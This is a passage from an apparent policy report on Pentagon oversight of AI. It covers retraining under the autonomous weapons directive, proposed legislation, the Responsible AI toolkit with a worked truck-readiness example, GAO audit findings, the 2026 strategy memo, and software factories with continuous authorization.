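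### When retraining makes a new weapon

Suppose the senior officials have approved an autonomous drone that attacks military trucks, and a unit finds that it fails to detect trucks in snow. The unit retrains the image model on its own recent video. The drone may now attack different things, even though its airframe, warhead and hand-written code are unchanged.

The directive requires a new senior review if a modified weapon differs "substantially" from the approved one, so that it falls outside the approval. The relevant differences are in the system's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Engineers could disagree about whether retraining the drone's network changes its algorithm, because the network keeps the same structure but its learned values change, and those values determine what the drone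 attacks. Snow may also be a new environment, depending on what the officials approved.

A new test is easier to justify than a new review. After initial operational testing, further changes must undergo appropriate testing, as DOT&E directs, to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service cites machine learning as one cause of changes that require retesting. Builders also have a reason to make weapons easy to retrain, since under the directive the senior officials must verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

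A small test can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Say the retrained drone finds 90% of military trucks in snow, up from 70%, but now mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a military one, up from one in 1,000. If the unit tests it on 200 pictures of civilian trucks, there is a 37% chance that the drone makes no mistakes (0.995^200), in which case the unit would see only the improvement. To support a claim that the error rate is still below one in 1,000, the unit would need to test 2,995 pictures without an error. A computer can process them in minutes, but somebody has to collect and label thousands of pictures of civilian trucks in snow.

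A unit that retrains every week may make ten changes, each too small to look substantial, that together produce a very different weapon. Under the directive, the baseline is the previously approved system, so the unit should compare each new version with the one senior officials approved, not with last week's. To do this, it needs to keep the approved version and its test results.

The directive doesn't name an official who decides whether a change is substantial. The heads of the services must submit weapons that need review, and a working group of Pentagon offices can advise them when their representatives ask. A unit in the field would have to send its question up that chain, and it might retrain the model again before it got an answer. To avoid this, the original approval could set limits, such as the permitted targets and terrain, the tests to repeat and the highest acceptable error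 rate for civilian vehicles. A unit could then retrain within those limits and ask for a new review only if it went beyond them. The directive's wording seems to allow this, because it ties the need for a new review to the scope of the old approval.

### Proposals to change the directive

Several people who follow the directive closely think it helps weapon developers more than it limits them. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version and wrote a commentary on the new one, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to get one, while the revision set up a process for getting one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought commanders and project managers would take the revision as a "green light" because they now knew which criteria they had to meet.

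The details mostly support this view. The 2023 revision added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and extended the one for base and ship defences to networked weapons with remote operators. Breaking Defense pointed out that such a weapon may still fire if it loses contact with its operator, which could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, or kill people if the weapon malfunctions. Mary Wareham, a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint", and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

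Still, a rule can discourage developers without prohibiting anything. If a colonel in charge of requirements thought policy banned weapons with no human in the loop, the colonel's office may not have asked for any. The lack of senior reviews up to 2019 could mean that no weapon was ready for review or that developers designed their weapons to avoid it.

Tan's article in Just Security calls for clearer definitions rather than a new policy. In one of Tan's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one as members of the group the commander selected, or whether that would be a new selection by the machines. Tan also argues that AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action have no clear place in the directive,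 and that future autonomy may lie more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon. For unit-built tools, the gap around planning agents matters more than the swarm question, since many units are likely to build such agents and few will build swarms.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, of 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the one available to units.

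On 8 June, U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would turn much of the directive into law and extend it. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would have to verify each autonomous weapon and each "artificial intelligence capability" before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding. A verification would last three years and cover substantially similar variants, so the bill would leave the question about retraining open.

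The bill sorts weapons into two levels by the risk to life if they fail, and AI capabilities into two levels by the risk to data and missions. An AI capability that uses personal data protected by privacy law goes into the higher level, which would probably include a dashboard that handles soldiers' medical records. The levels would make little difference to the review, because the under secretary would have to verify both against the same list, and the higher level adds only a privacy assessment for AI capabilities.

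It is hard to tell how much unit-built software the bill would cover. The bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence capability", and its exceptions include unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. If those exceptions also apply to AI capabilities, the bill wouldn't cover the dashboard or the detector, and its coverage of the ranking program would remain open to dispute. If they don't, the under secretary might have to verify every agent on GenAI.mil before anyone built a prototype, which is impossible at a rate of 103,000 agents in five weeks. The criteria also fit such agents badly. For example, the under secretary would have to verify that a capability completes "engagements" within the intended time and area, which makes no sense for an agent that summarizes repair records.

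Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the annual defence authorization act. The committee's version would require records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could be especially useful for software that many units share. But the committee made DOT&E, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds, responsible for ensuring adequate tests.

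The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. A House subcommittee has also proposed language on AI that influences decisions about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this language would include systems for operational planning, target development and engagement recommendations. It would therefore cover the target-ranking program without anyone having to decide whether the program is a weapon.

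None of these provisions was law at the start of December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December.

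## The Responsible AI toolkit and what auditors found

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI apply even to tools that fall outside the weapons directive, such as a dashboard that lists which trucks can be driven. The Department of Defense adopted the principles in February 2020 for both combat and non-combat uses. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has since tried to turn them into steps that a project team can follow. The department calls the whole approach Responsible AI.

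### From five principles to a questionnaire

CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the guide to those steps, lists the five principles:

- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the people concerned understand the technology well enough, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
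- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.

Reliability is probably the hardest of these for a unit-built tool to meet. If an officer plans convoys with an agent meant for a weekly meeting, that falls outside the agent's defined use, and the unit's earlier tests may not apply.

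The principles don't specify who is responsible for carrying them out. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set six priority areas, or tenets, for putting them into practice, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. The tenets cover governance, troops' trust in AI, how the department develops and buys it, formal requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. Most of them concern the department's organization and processes more than any single tool. For example, the tenet on requirements is about including Responsible AI in the formal requirements for new systems, but an agent built by a sergeant usually has no formal requirements.

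In 2022 the department's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* divided the tenets into 64 tasks, called lines of effort, and assigned them to offices across the department. One result was the toolkit, which the CDAO released on 14 November 2023 and announced in *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023). It has a long questionnaire and a list of more than 70 software tools that help users answer it. The toolkit's sources include worksheets from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the AI risk framework from NIST, according to the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*.

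The guide gives an example of turning a principle into something an engineer can measure. Suppose a team wants its program for detecting and tracking objects to be governable. The toolkit directs the team to software that estimates the uncertainty of each detection, or that flags images unlike the training data. A program trained on desert images could then warn its users when it starts receiving images of snow.

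The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority. The CDAO's main argument for using it is that the paperwork will help a project through a legal review or an authorization to operate (ATO). That is a decent incentive for a team that faces either. But a soldier whose agent inherits a platform's ATO may face neither, and so has much less reason to fill in the questionnaire.

The CDAO launched a version of the toolkit for generative AI on 11 December 2024 (*GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). This GenAI Toolkit puts into practice an earlier memorandum on how the department's organisations should deal with the risks of generative AI before they cause harm. It should suit most unit-built agents better than the 2023 version, whose questions on collecting and labelling training data are designed for teams that train their own models.

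### The six steps, applied to one agent

The questionnaire follows SHIELD, a six-step assessment whose name is an acronym of its steps. Suppose a maintenance sergeant in a battalion with 120 trucks builds an agent that reads the repair records each evening and lists the trucks that can be driven the next day.

**Set Foundations.** The sergeant identifies the laws and policies that apply, works out what could go wrong, and records it in short "statements of concern", each with an estimated impact and likelihood. One might read: "The agent may list a truck with bad brakes as ready. Impact high, likelihood unknown." The questions in CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* also cover what could happen if people use the system for another purpose, which would prompt the sergeant to think about convoys. The questions about translating operational needs into technical specifications, checking whether treaties require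 a review, and ranking risks with a Joint Staff manual are better suited to a large programme.

**Hone Operationalizations.** Here the sergeant decides how to measure each concern. This part of CDAO's questionnaire, the *SHIELD Assessment*, contains over 50 numbered questions and tasks, and several are very good. One is whether some types of error are worse than others. If a tenth of the trucks are broken, an agent that called every truck ready would be right 90% of the time but miss every broken truck, so the sergeant should count missed broken trucks separately. Another is whether AI does anything here that an ordinary program couldn't. If the records have a field for each truck's status, a database search would produce the list, and the sergeant should delete the agent.

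The battalion can answer only some of the data questions. The sergeant is better placed than any central office to know that mechanics update the records two days late, but nobody in the battalion can find out how the language model's supplier collected or labelled the model's training data.

**Improve & Innovate.** The sergeant changes the agent to reduce the risks. The agent could quote the record behind each verdict and mark a truck "unknown" if its record is more than two days old. A mechanic could also check every truck picked for a convoy. The toolkit's software list is less helpful because most of the tools are open-source programs that the CDAO does not endorse and personnel may not install without the usual approval.

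**Evaluate Progress.** The sergeant tests the agent against the measures from the Hone step. On any one day, only 12 of the 120 trucks are broken. If the agent catches all 12, the sergeant can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that it misses fewer than about 22% of broken trucks. To lower that limit to 5%, the agent would have to catch 59 broken trucks without missing any. The sergeant could find these cases in old records where a mechanic's later inspection shows whether the truck was broken, as long as those records did not guide the agent's design.

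**Log for Traceability.** The sergeant writes down the agent's instructions, the model version, the test results and the known faults, and stores them where a successor will find them.

**Detect via Continuous Monitoring.** After release, the sergeant checks whether the agent's performance is getting worse. This is fairly easy with trucks, because if the agent lists a truck as ready and it won't start in the morning, that is a recorded error. The sergeant should repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model, and keep the old method available in case the agent has to be switched off.

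The hours below are rough guesses for a sergeant who knows trucks well but has no training in testing.

| Step | Help the sergeant would probably need | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set Foundations | An officer who might use the list; perhaps a privacy or legal adviser | 4 |
| Hone Operationalizations | Somebody who can design a test | 8 |
| Improve & Innovate | None for changes to instructions; the platform's staff for new software | 4 |
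| Evaluate Progress | A mechanic to settle doubtful cases | 10 |
| Log for Traceability | None | 2 |
| Detect via Continuous Monitoring | Drivers who report breakdowns | 1 a week, plus about 10 for each model update |

That makes 28 hours before first use for a tool that may have taken an afternoon to build. The time could be well spent on a list used to decide which trucks go on a convoy, but it would be wasted on an agent that formats leave notices. Spending 28 hours on each of the roughly 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil would take 2.9 million hours.

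The CDAO's guide advises even "teams of one", who build a capability for a need they have found themselves, to work through all the steps and roles. A short version, the RAI Toolkit LITE, consists mainly of the "gates", or issues that a team should settle before it moves to the next stage. It would probably cut the sergeant's 28 hours a good deal. However, the guide lets each project set the measures and thresholds for its gates, so a sergeant working alone would both set the standards for the tool and judge whether it met them.

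The roles cause a similar problem. Each item in the toolkit shows who is responsible, who is accountable, who gives support, and whom to consult or inform. In a programme these are different people, so an engineer who skips a test has to explain it to somebody. A sergeant working alone fills every role and has no one else to explain it to.

SHIELD can therefore catch the mistakes of a careful but inexperienced builder, such as the wrong measure of error, out-of-date records or no fallback. It is much less effective with a builder in a hurry, who can write "low risk" in every box. Builders can export their answers as a file, and a platform could require that file before an agent gets more than a few users. A second unit could then spot-check the answers.

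### Who writes the guidance and who carries it out

Under the 2022 pathway, the CDAO writes guidance and oversees policy, while the "components" (the military services, defence agencies and commands) handle execution. The components must also find the people and resources themselves. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first tasks the components finished was appointing or hiring leads for Responsible AI.

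This division makes sense because the Navy knows more about ships than the CDAO does, and a central office could never review every tool. But the guidance has to go from the CDAO to a component's lead, and then through several headquarters, before it reaches a battalion. At each level, someone with other duties has to pass it on.

Three parts of the CDAO share the central work. The Responsible AI Division was assigned to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to ease policy barriers. A policy branch compares AI uses with existing rules to find gaps, and a capabilities branch plans to collect lessons from the tools and share them across the department. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

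### What GAO found in ten cases

GAO examined how this works in practice in response to a request in a Senate committee report. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit, lists the ten components that GAO surveyed: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each component answered questions about one use of AI. These uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

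The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, which also gives most of the figures in this table.

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
| --- | --- |
| At least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 had taken one |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps to set them up |
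| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 reported none |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |

The components did best at setting up committees and worse at what those committees are supposed to ensure. The three that did not know about monitoring are the most worrying, because outputs will probably go unchecked if nobody knows who is supposed to monitor them.

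The other gaps are harder to interpret. A component with no requirements matching the tenets may have ignored safety, or it may have written sensible requirements in different words. An office that has identified no operational risks may run a harmless tool, or it may never have looked for risks. The findings also come from the components' own survey answers, which are weaker evidence than tests of the systems would be.

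GAO warned that its ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are across the department. Even a random sample of ten would give only a rough estimate. If four of the ten had a gap, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The cases do show that gaps exist in large organisations that had appointed people to prevent them. The gaps will often be worse for an agent built by a sergeant, because the component may not know the agent exists, whereas it at least knew about the case it described to the auditors.

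Two of the answers directly concern unit-built tools. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where mistakes are often most dangerous. The Air Force reported that companies were not transparent about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. If a whole service can't get that information from a supplier, inexperience doesn't explain the sergeant's trouble with the data questions.

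Central coordination had also lapsed. The CDAO did not convene the Responsible AI Working Council, where components have exchanged information since May 2021, from late 2024 until August 2025. Its officials blamed competing work, including a government-wide effort on AI risk and writing the generative AI toolkit, which the components would have to apply.

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting other components' practices while building its own governance system. The council has resumed meeting, but it had no charter setting its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO thought it could lapse again.

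A 2023 memorandum authorized ten posts in the Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. Bot Mutiny reports that CDAO officials did not expect to fill the division's seven vacancies while the office was restructuring. Four years after the department issued the pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished, according to the CDAO's own records from April 2026. This count gives every task equal weight, so it can't show whether the 35 finished ones were the important ones.

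GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but EconoTimes reported in late October that they were still open. Agreement doesn't always lead to quick action. In an earlier report, GAO had recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department said in August 2024 that it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but a year later it had not updated GAO.

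### What 378 use cases leave out

CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. They were still collecting information and thought the true total was probably higher.

GAO describes a use case as a specific scenario in which people use AI, and gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's flagship system for finding objects in images and video. By that standard, one entry can be a system with users in many commands, and GenAI.mil could be a single entry even if its users build thousands of agents. The number 378 therefore can't be compared with the number of tools or used to work out how many reviewers the department needs.

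Unit-built tools may be missing for other reasons too. A component can report only what its headquarters knows about, and a soldier who builds an agent on an approved platform may have no duty to tell anyone. Some agents last only a few weeks, so a yearly count would miss them. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense is exempt, as GAO notes in a report on generative AI. The exemption makes sense for secret systems, but it also removes one of the few outside pressures to keep a complete list.

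The automatic registry that Joyce proposes would list tools but not their use cases. Somebody would still have to ask what people do with the tools, since the same agent may be used for both a weekly meeting and the next day's convoy.

### How the January 2026 strategy changed the term

The AI strategy memorandum that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 changes the emphasis of Responsible AI. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the Department of War rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. It also calls for models free of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. Contracts for AI services must include the words "any lawful use" within 180 days, and the CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", a term the memorandum doesn't define.

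Hegseth gave a short definition of Responsible AI in a speech at SpaceX that month. According to Lopez's official report of the speech, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the term now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. Truthfulness overlaps with the old principle of reliability, but the definition leaves out well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, traceable methods and the ability to switch a system off. These omitted parts would help most with the sergeant's agent, which could be secure, lawful and free of ideology and still send out a truck with bad brakes.

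Hegseth also declared that "Gone are the days of equitable AI", which is hard to reconcile with the second of the five principles. The Pentagon's complaint is reasonable, since a model that slants its answers or refuses lawful orders is a poor military tool. But the toolkit's questions about bias also have an ordinary engineering use. One is whether the data contains too few examples of some class. A team that skips these questions because they sound political would miss, for example, that its image model was trained on hardly any pictures of trucks in snow.

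The memorandum does not withdraw the 2020 principles, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements them. But the memorandum orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. A unit that adopts the toolkit can't easily tell which parts its superiors still want.

The Barrier Removal Board's power to waive non-statutory rules goes further than the change of wording, because the memorandum makes no exception for safety tests. The principles, the tenets, the pathway and the manual on realistic tests of AI are all departmental policy. The autonomous weapons directive is too, but it is unclear whether the board could waive the tests it requires. The board can't waive the federal information security law, but it could probably relax some of the department's own procedures for ATOs.

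Most unit-built tools have few requirements to waive, because the toolkit is voluntary and the agent already inherits its ATO. The memorandum is more likely to affect them through the pace it sets. It orders the CDAO to measure how quickly the main AI projects deploy, how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the usage and mission figures. Mission impact could include harm from errors, but the memorandum doesn't require an error rate.

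The Pentagon argues that AI is a race and that delay also leads to deaths. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, as saying that "Speed defines victory in the AI era". As an alternative to long tests, the memorandum proposes that small teams give tools to operators, collect feedback within days and release updates.

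That is a serious argument, and for some faults the method will work better than a formal test. If the sergeant's agent lists a truck that won't start, the drivers will complain and the sergeant can fix the instructions within hours. The method works badly for faults that users can't see and for faults so harmful that even one is unacceptable.

Supporters of the older approach also claimed to favour speed. The 2022 pathway's reasoning was that troops hesitate to use tools they don't trust, so evidence of safety makes them adopt AI faster. That reasoning is doubtful for small tools, because soldiers seem to have taken up agents eagerly without much evidence of safety. The danger may be that they trust these tools too much.

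A more practical objection to the memorandum is that the board needs experts who can tell redundant tests from necessary ones. Waiving a redundant test saves months, but a mistake can get somebody killed. Hegseth created the board while both the Responsible AI Division and the Pentagon's independent test office were short of staff. "Any lawful use" contracts add to the department's work, because suppliers can no longer limit how the military uses their models and the department has to set sensible limits itself.

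The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering now oversees both the CDAO, with its Responsible AI staff, and the board that can waive the rules. This should make disputes quicker to settle, but an official who thinks a waiver is dangerous has to raise the objection with a boss whose job is to remove barriers.

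## Software factories and continuous authorization

The Responsible AI toolkit depends on people answering its questions honestly. Military software factories instead automate much of the checking, so every new version of a program goes through the same tests and scans, however busy its developers are. These factories are standing teams that work much like a commercial software company, with small groups, frequent releases and regular contact with users.

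### Four factories

Kessel Run was the Air Force's first software factory. Its official name was Detachment 12, and its first members were airmen, civilians and contractors, according to Newell's *Detachment 12 stands up to provide combat software*. They were to write applications for combat units, while a central official kept authority over acquisition.

In March 2025, a summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force software factories* said Kessel Run was "changing the way it does business", which angered some people. In February 2026, Kessel Run launched a programme for the next generation of Air Operations Centers, the headquarters that coordinate military aircraft around the world. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center* lists AI and data fusion among the technologies it wants. The factory hopes to award a contract in June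 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force launches program to modernize Air Operations Centers*. These plans make Kessel Run look more like an ordinary programme office than it did at the start.

Platform One, also run by the Air Force, mostly helps other teams develop software. Its Party Bus service is a shared environment where they can write and deploy programs. The Pentagon's criteria for continuous authorization use Party Bus as an example of how a factory should work.

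The Army Software Factory in Austin, Texas, trains soldiers who apply from other jobs. *Army & ACC* (Fath, 2026) reports that one of its engineers used to operate a radar that locates enemy artillery and now works on targeting applications. In January 2026 the Army signed a ten-year agreement with Austin Community College to support the factory. *Infantry officer finds new mission at Army Software Factory* (Fath, 2026) describes an infantry officer who leads six of its teams. The teams built a tool for reporting ammunition, water and equipment that several divisions now use instead of radio calls and spreadsheets.

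The Marine Corps Software Factory opened on the same site in March 2023 as a three-year pilot. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, Marines spend three months learning the basics, then work in pairs with industry experts, and then build software for 24 months. About 15 Marines worked there in spring 2025. An engineer quoted in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps could expand software factory, create new MOS* hoped for 50 or 60, but the Corps' leaders had not agreed. The factory was still operating about two weeks after the three years ended. Stpierre (2026), in *Marine Innovation Unit supports Marine Corps Software Factory*, photographed a captain updating software there on 26 March 2026.

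The people who write most factory software will not use it, so it is not unit-built in the strict sense. The Marines would like to bring developers and users closer together. Under the engineer's proposal, graduates would form software platoons alongside large Marine formations and build whatever the local commander needed.

### From a developer's change to a running program

Software factories practise DevSecOps, in which one team handles development, security and operations. Its main tool is the pipeline, a chain of automated checks with "control gates" that stop a program if it falls below a set threshold. The U.S. Army (2024) wants to automate its pipelines as far as possible.

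Suppose a factory team builds a tool that tells a battalion how much drinking water each company has left. Each company sends a short written report every morning. A language model finds the number of gallons in the report, and ordinary code divides it by the company's daily use.

1. A developer changes the code and commits it, which means saving it to a shared store that records who changed which lines and when. The commit starts the pipeline.
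2. Automated tests run the code on inputs with known answers. One test might confirm that 800 gallons, at 400 gallons a day, last two days.
3. Security scanners look for weaknesses. Some read the code for dangerous patterns, such as a password written into it, and some attack a running copy. Others list every outside component in a "software bill of materials" and compare it with a public catalogue of known flaws.
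4. The pipeline assembles the program from hardened components, which are standard parts that a security team has stripped of unnecessary functions, configured safely and scanned.
5. Scripts install the program and set up its servers. Because the scripts do this the same way every time, the system in use matches the one the team tested.
6. Monitoring software watches for intrusions and failures, alerts the security staff and can shut down a part that misbehaves.
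7. If a release causes trouble, the team rolls back to the previous version, often within minutes.

A software factory improves on emailing a spreadsheet around a headquarters because the factory can correct a program for all its users at once. A battalion that found a mistake in its spreadsheet would have to track down every copy.

### How the Pentagon approves a process instead of each release

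An ordinary authorization to operate (ATO) covers a system as it was when assessors examined it, so even a tiny change can start a new review. An Army captain said that a one-line change had held up a COVID-19 contact-tracing app for six months in 2021 (Wills, 2026, *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*).

Under a continuous authorization, officials approve the way a team makes and monitors its software. The team can then release new versions without asking again, as long as each stays within agreed limits on security risk. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) sets three conditions:

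- The team monitors all its security controls continuously, and the authorizing official can see the results on a dashboard. Automated checks should run as close to real time as feasible, while manual ones can follow a slower schedule.
- The team can respond to attacks in real time or close to it. Scanning for flaws and patching them isn't enough.
- The team uses an approved DevSecOps design, which protects the software supply chain, meaning everything that goes into the program and the tools that build it.

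The authorizing official and the service's chief information security officer take the evidence to their counterpart at the Pentagon, who decides whether to grant approval. The approval has no expiry date, but the Pentagon can withdraw it after a security incident caused by bad practice, or if monitoring shows that security has become poor. The system may then return to its ordinary ATO.

The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* requires a software factory to already hold an ATO with no serious open findings. Outside specialists must try to break into its systems within 90 days and every year after that. Assessors also score the factory's processes and people, so it has to show that each member has the right training and that no one person holds too much control.

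The criteria separately address software that leaves the factory's own servers. If a Navy factory sends a program to a ship, the ship has its own authorization to operate (ATO), and the two sides must agree on how to transfer the software and return results. The factory's approval therefore doesn't automatically cover a program everywhere it runs.

Some teams seem to have taken the benefits without meeting such conditions. Rise8's *History* says that many organisations got continuous releases "without doing the work", which it calls "Shadow ATO", and that most insiders saw the 2022 memo as an attempt to clean this up. Rise8 sells help with continuous authorization, so it has an interest in describing other people's versions as sloppy, and it doesn't say how many organisations did this. But the Pentagon's own memo also said that programmes were concentrating on getting an ATO and neglecting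 the monitoring that should follow.

### What a tool inherits from its platform

Inherited authorization extends the same idea by letting tools built on a platform skip their own security reviews. Soldier-built Army tools and the agents on GenAI.mil have relied on this rule. The platform's administrators control who can log in, which data each user can reach and what the tool can connect to. If they do this well, a builder can't easily create a network vulnerability by mistake.

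But the rule drops two of the three things that assessors examine in a factory.

| | Ordinary ATO | Continuous authorization | Inherited authorization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What officials approve | One system at one time | A platform, its processes and its team | A platform |
| What happens to a new version | It may need a new review | It goes through the pipeline's tests and scans | It goes through whatever the platform checks automatically |
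| Who can make changes | The programme's developers | Trained people with separate roles | Any user with building rights |

A sergeant who builds an agent in an afternoon may never have heard of a control gate. The agent may also be mostly plain-English instructions and a link to a database, with little code to scan. A scanner that looks for dangerous code won't detect ambiguous instructions.

### When every scan passes and the answer is wrong

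With an approved process, the team knows which components are in its program, where they came from and whether they have published flaws. When researchers announce a flaw in a popular component, the team can find every program that contains it and replace the component quickly. Investigators can trace a fault in a release to the commit that caused it. This makes known flaws much easier to fix, though the software may still have undiscovered ones.

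Under the 2022 memo, a secure pipeline should also give users confidence that software "will perform as designed". That expectation is fairly reasonable for ordinary code with good tests, but much less so when a language model does part of the work.

In the water tool example, a company of 100 soldiers uses 400 gallons a day in hot weather. On Monday morning it reports, "800 gal in two trailers. Medics have condemned trailer 2." The language model extracts 800 gallons, and the tool shows two days of water. The battalion's staff plan the next delivery for Wednesday morning, but the company has only 400 drinkable gallons, which will run out by Tuesday morning.

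| Step | What the team sees | Why the error gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit | A complete record of the change | The record faithfully preserves an instruction to find "gallons on hand" |
| Automated tests | 800 divided by 400 is 2 | The test supplied the number, so the model had no report to misread |
| Security scans | No known flaws | Misreading a sentence isn't a security flaw |
| Hardened components | All parts come from the approved store | The parts work properly |
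| Deployment | The servers match the tested setup | The tested setup makes the same mistake |
| Monitoring | An answer in two seconds, and no intruders | The wrong answer has the right format |
| Rollback | The old version is ready | Nobody knows there is a reason to use it |

The soldiers will notice when they run out of water, and the company may radio in time. If the radio is down, or the staff trust the screen over the radio report, the mistake could put people in hospital with heatstroke.

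To catch the error in advance, the team would need old reports for which a supply sergeant had worked out how much water was usable. If one report in fifty mentions water that nobody can drink, a random sample of 59 reports has a 30% chance of including none of them (0.98^59). The team should therefore look for unusual cases like this and add them to the sample. A supply sergeant could probably name most of the types in ten minutes, which is a good reason to have users on the team.

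Even good tests help only if the pipeline runs them at the right time. Pipelines usually start when a developer commits a change. If the supplier replaces the model, nobody in the factory has committed anything, so the tests may not run. The team can ask the supplier to keep the old version available, or set the pipeline to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

Defenders of continuous authorization could fairly reply that the old ATO wouldn't have caught the water error either, because its assessors would have examined the same firewalls and logins, only more slowly. Replacing it with a pipeline therefore loses little ability to catch such errors, and the team can send out a correction the same day instead of waiting months. The greater danger is that people will take a modern, well-run security process as evidence that the tool's answers are correct.

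### Adding a test of the answers

A factory could add a gate for AI quality. The pipeline could run the water tool on several hundred old reports before each release and stop the release if too many answers were wrong. Software teams outside the military already test language models this way.

But frequent releases give a bad tool many chances to pass. Suppose each release must answer 59 new questions without an error. A tool that gets 5% of questions wrong has only a 4.8% chance of passing. But if the team submits 20 releases in a month and none is any better, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. A sensible approval process would therefore count failed attempts as evidence against later releases.

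Since 2022, the CDAO has been building shared software for such tests, called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge* describes it as a set of compatible tools for testing AI models across the department. A shared set makes sense given that Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, a page by one of the contractors, calls the department's testing "quite fragmented", with each programme writing its own tools.

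JATIC's call to industry in November 2022 was for tools to test object detection and image classification. *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) lists language processing, systems integration, tests of people working with machines, and performance monitoring as "out-of-scope" issues that the programme also hoped to address. Those four subjects cover most of what could go wrong with the water tool. A platoon with an image model for its drone would benefit more from the original tools, if it had labelled pictures to test with.

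*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of CDAO slides, is meant to help working-level testers without AI expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution". That goal is realistic and probably right for small tools. But the slides are written for testers, and a battalion usually has none.

There is little public evidence that units use JATIC on the tools they build. The CDAO advertises it as a resource for testing models and making results reproducible and traceable, but doesn't name a battalion or software factory that has put it in its pipeline, though some may well have. Soldiers who build on a platform are unlikely to install a separate test suite, so they would have to be able to run the tests by pressing a button on the platform.

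### The Army's faster approvals

The Army has changed how it approves software more than how it tests it. A policy described by ExecutiveGov requires certified platforms for Army software that needs an authorization to operate (ATO), and certified pipelines for teams that release continuously. Leo Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, said in Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026) that by April 2026 the service had four platforms with continuous authorization, one at a command and three in programme offices. He said the Army had also cut the number of people who authorize software at network level to about seven.

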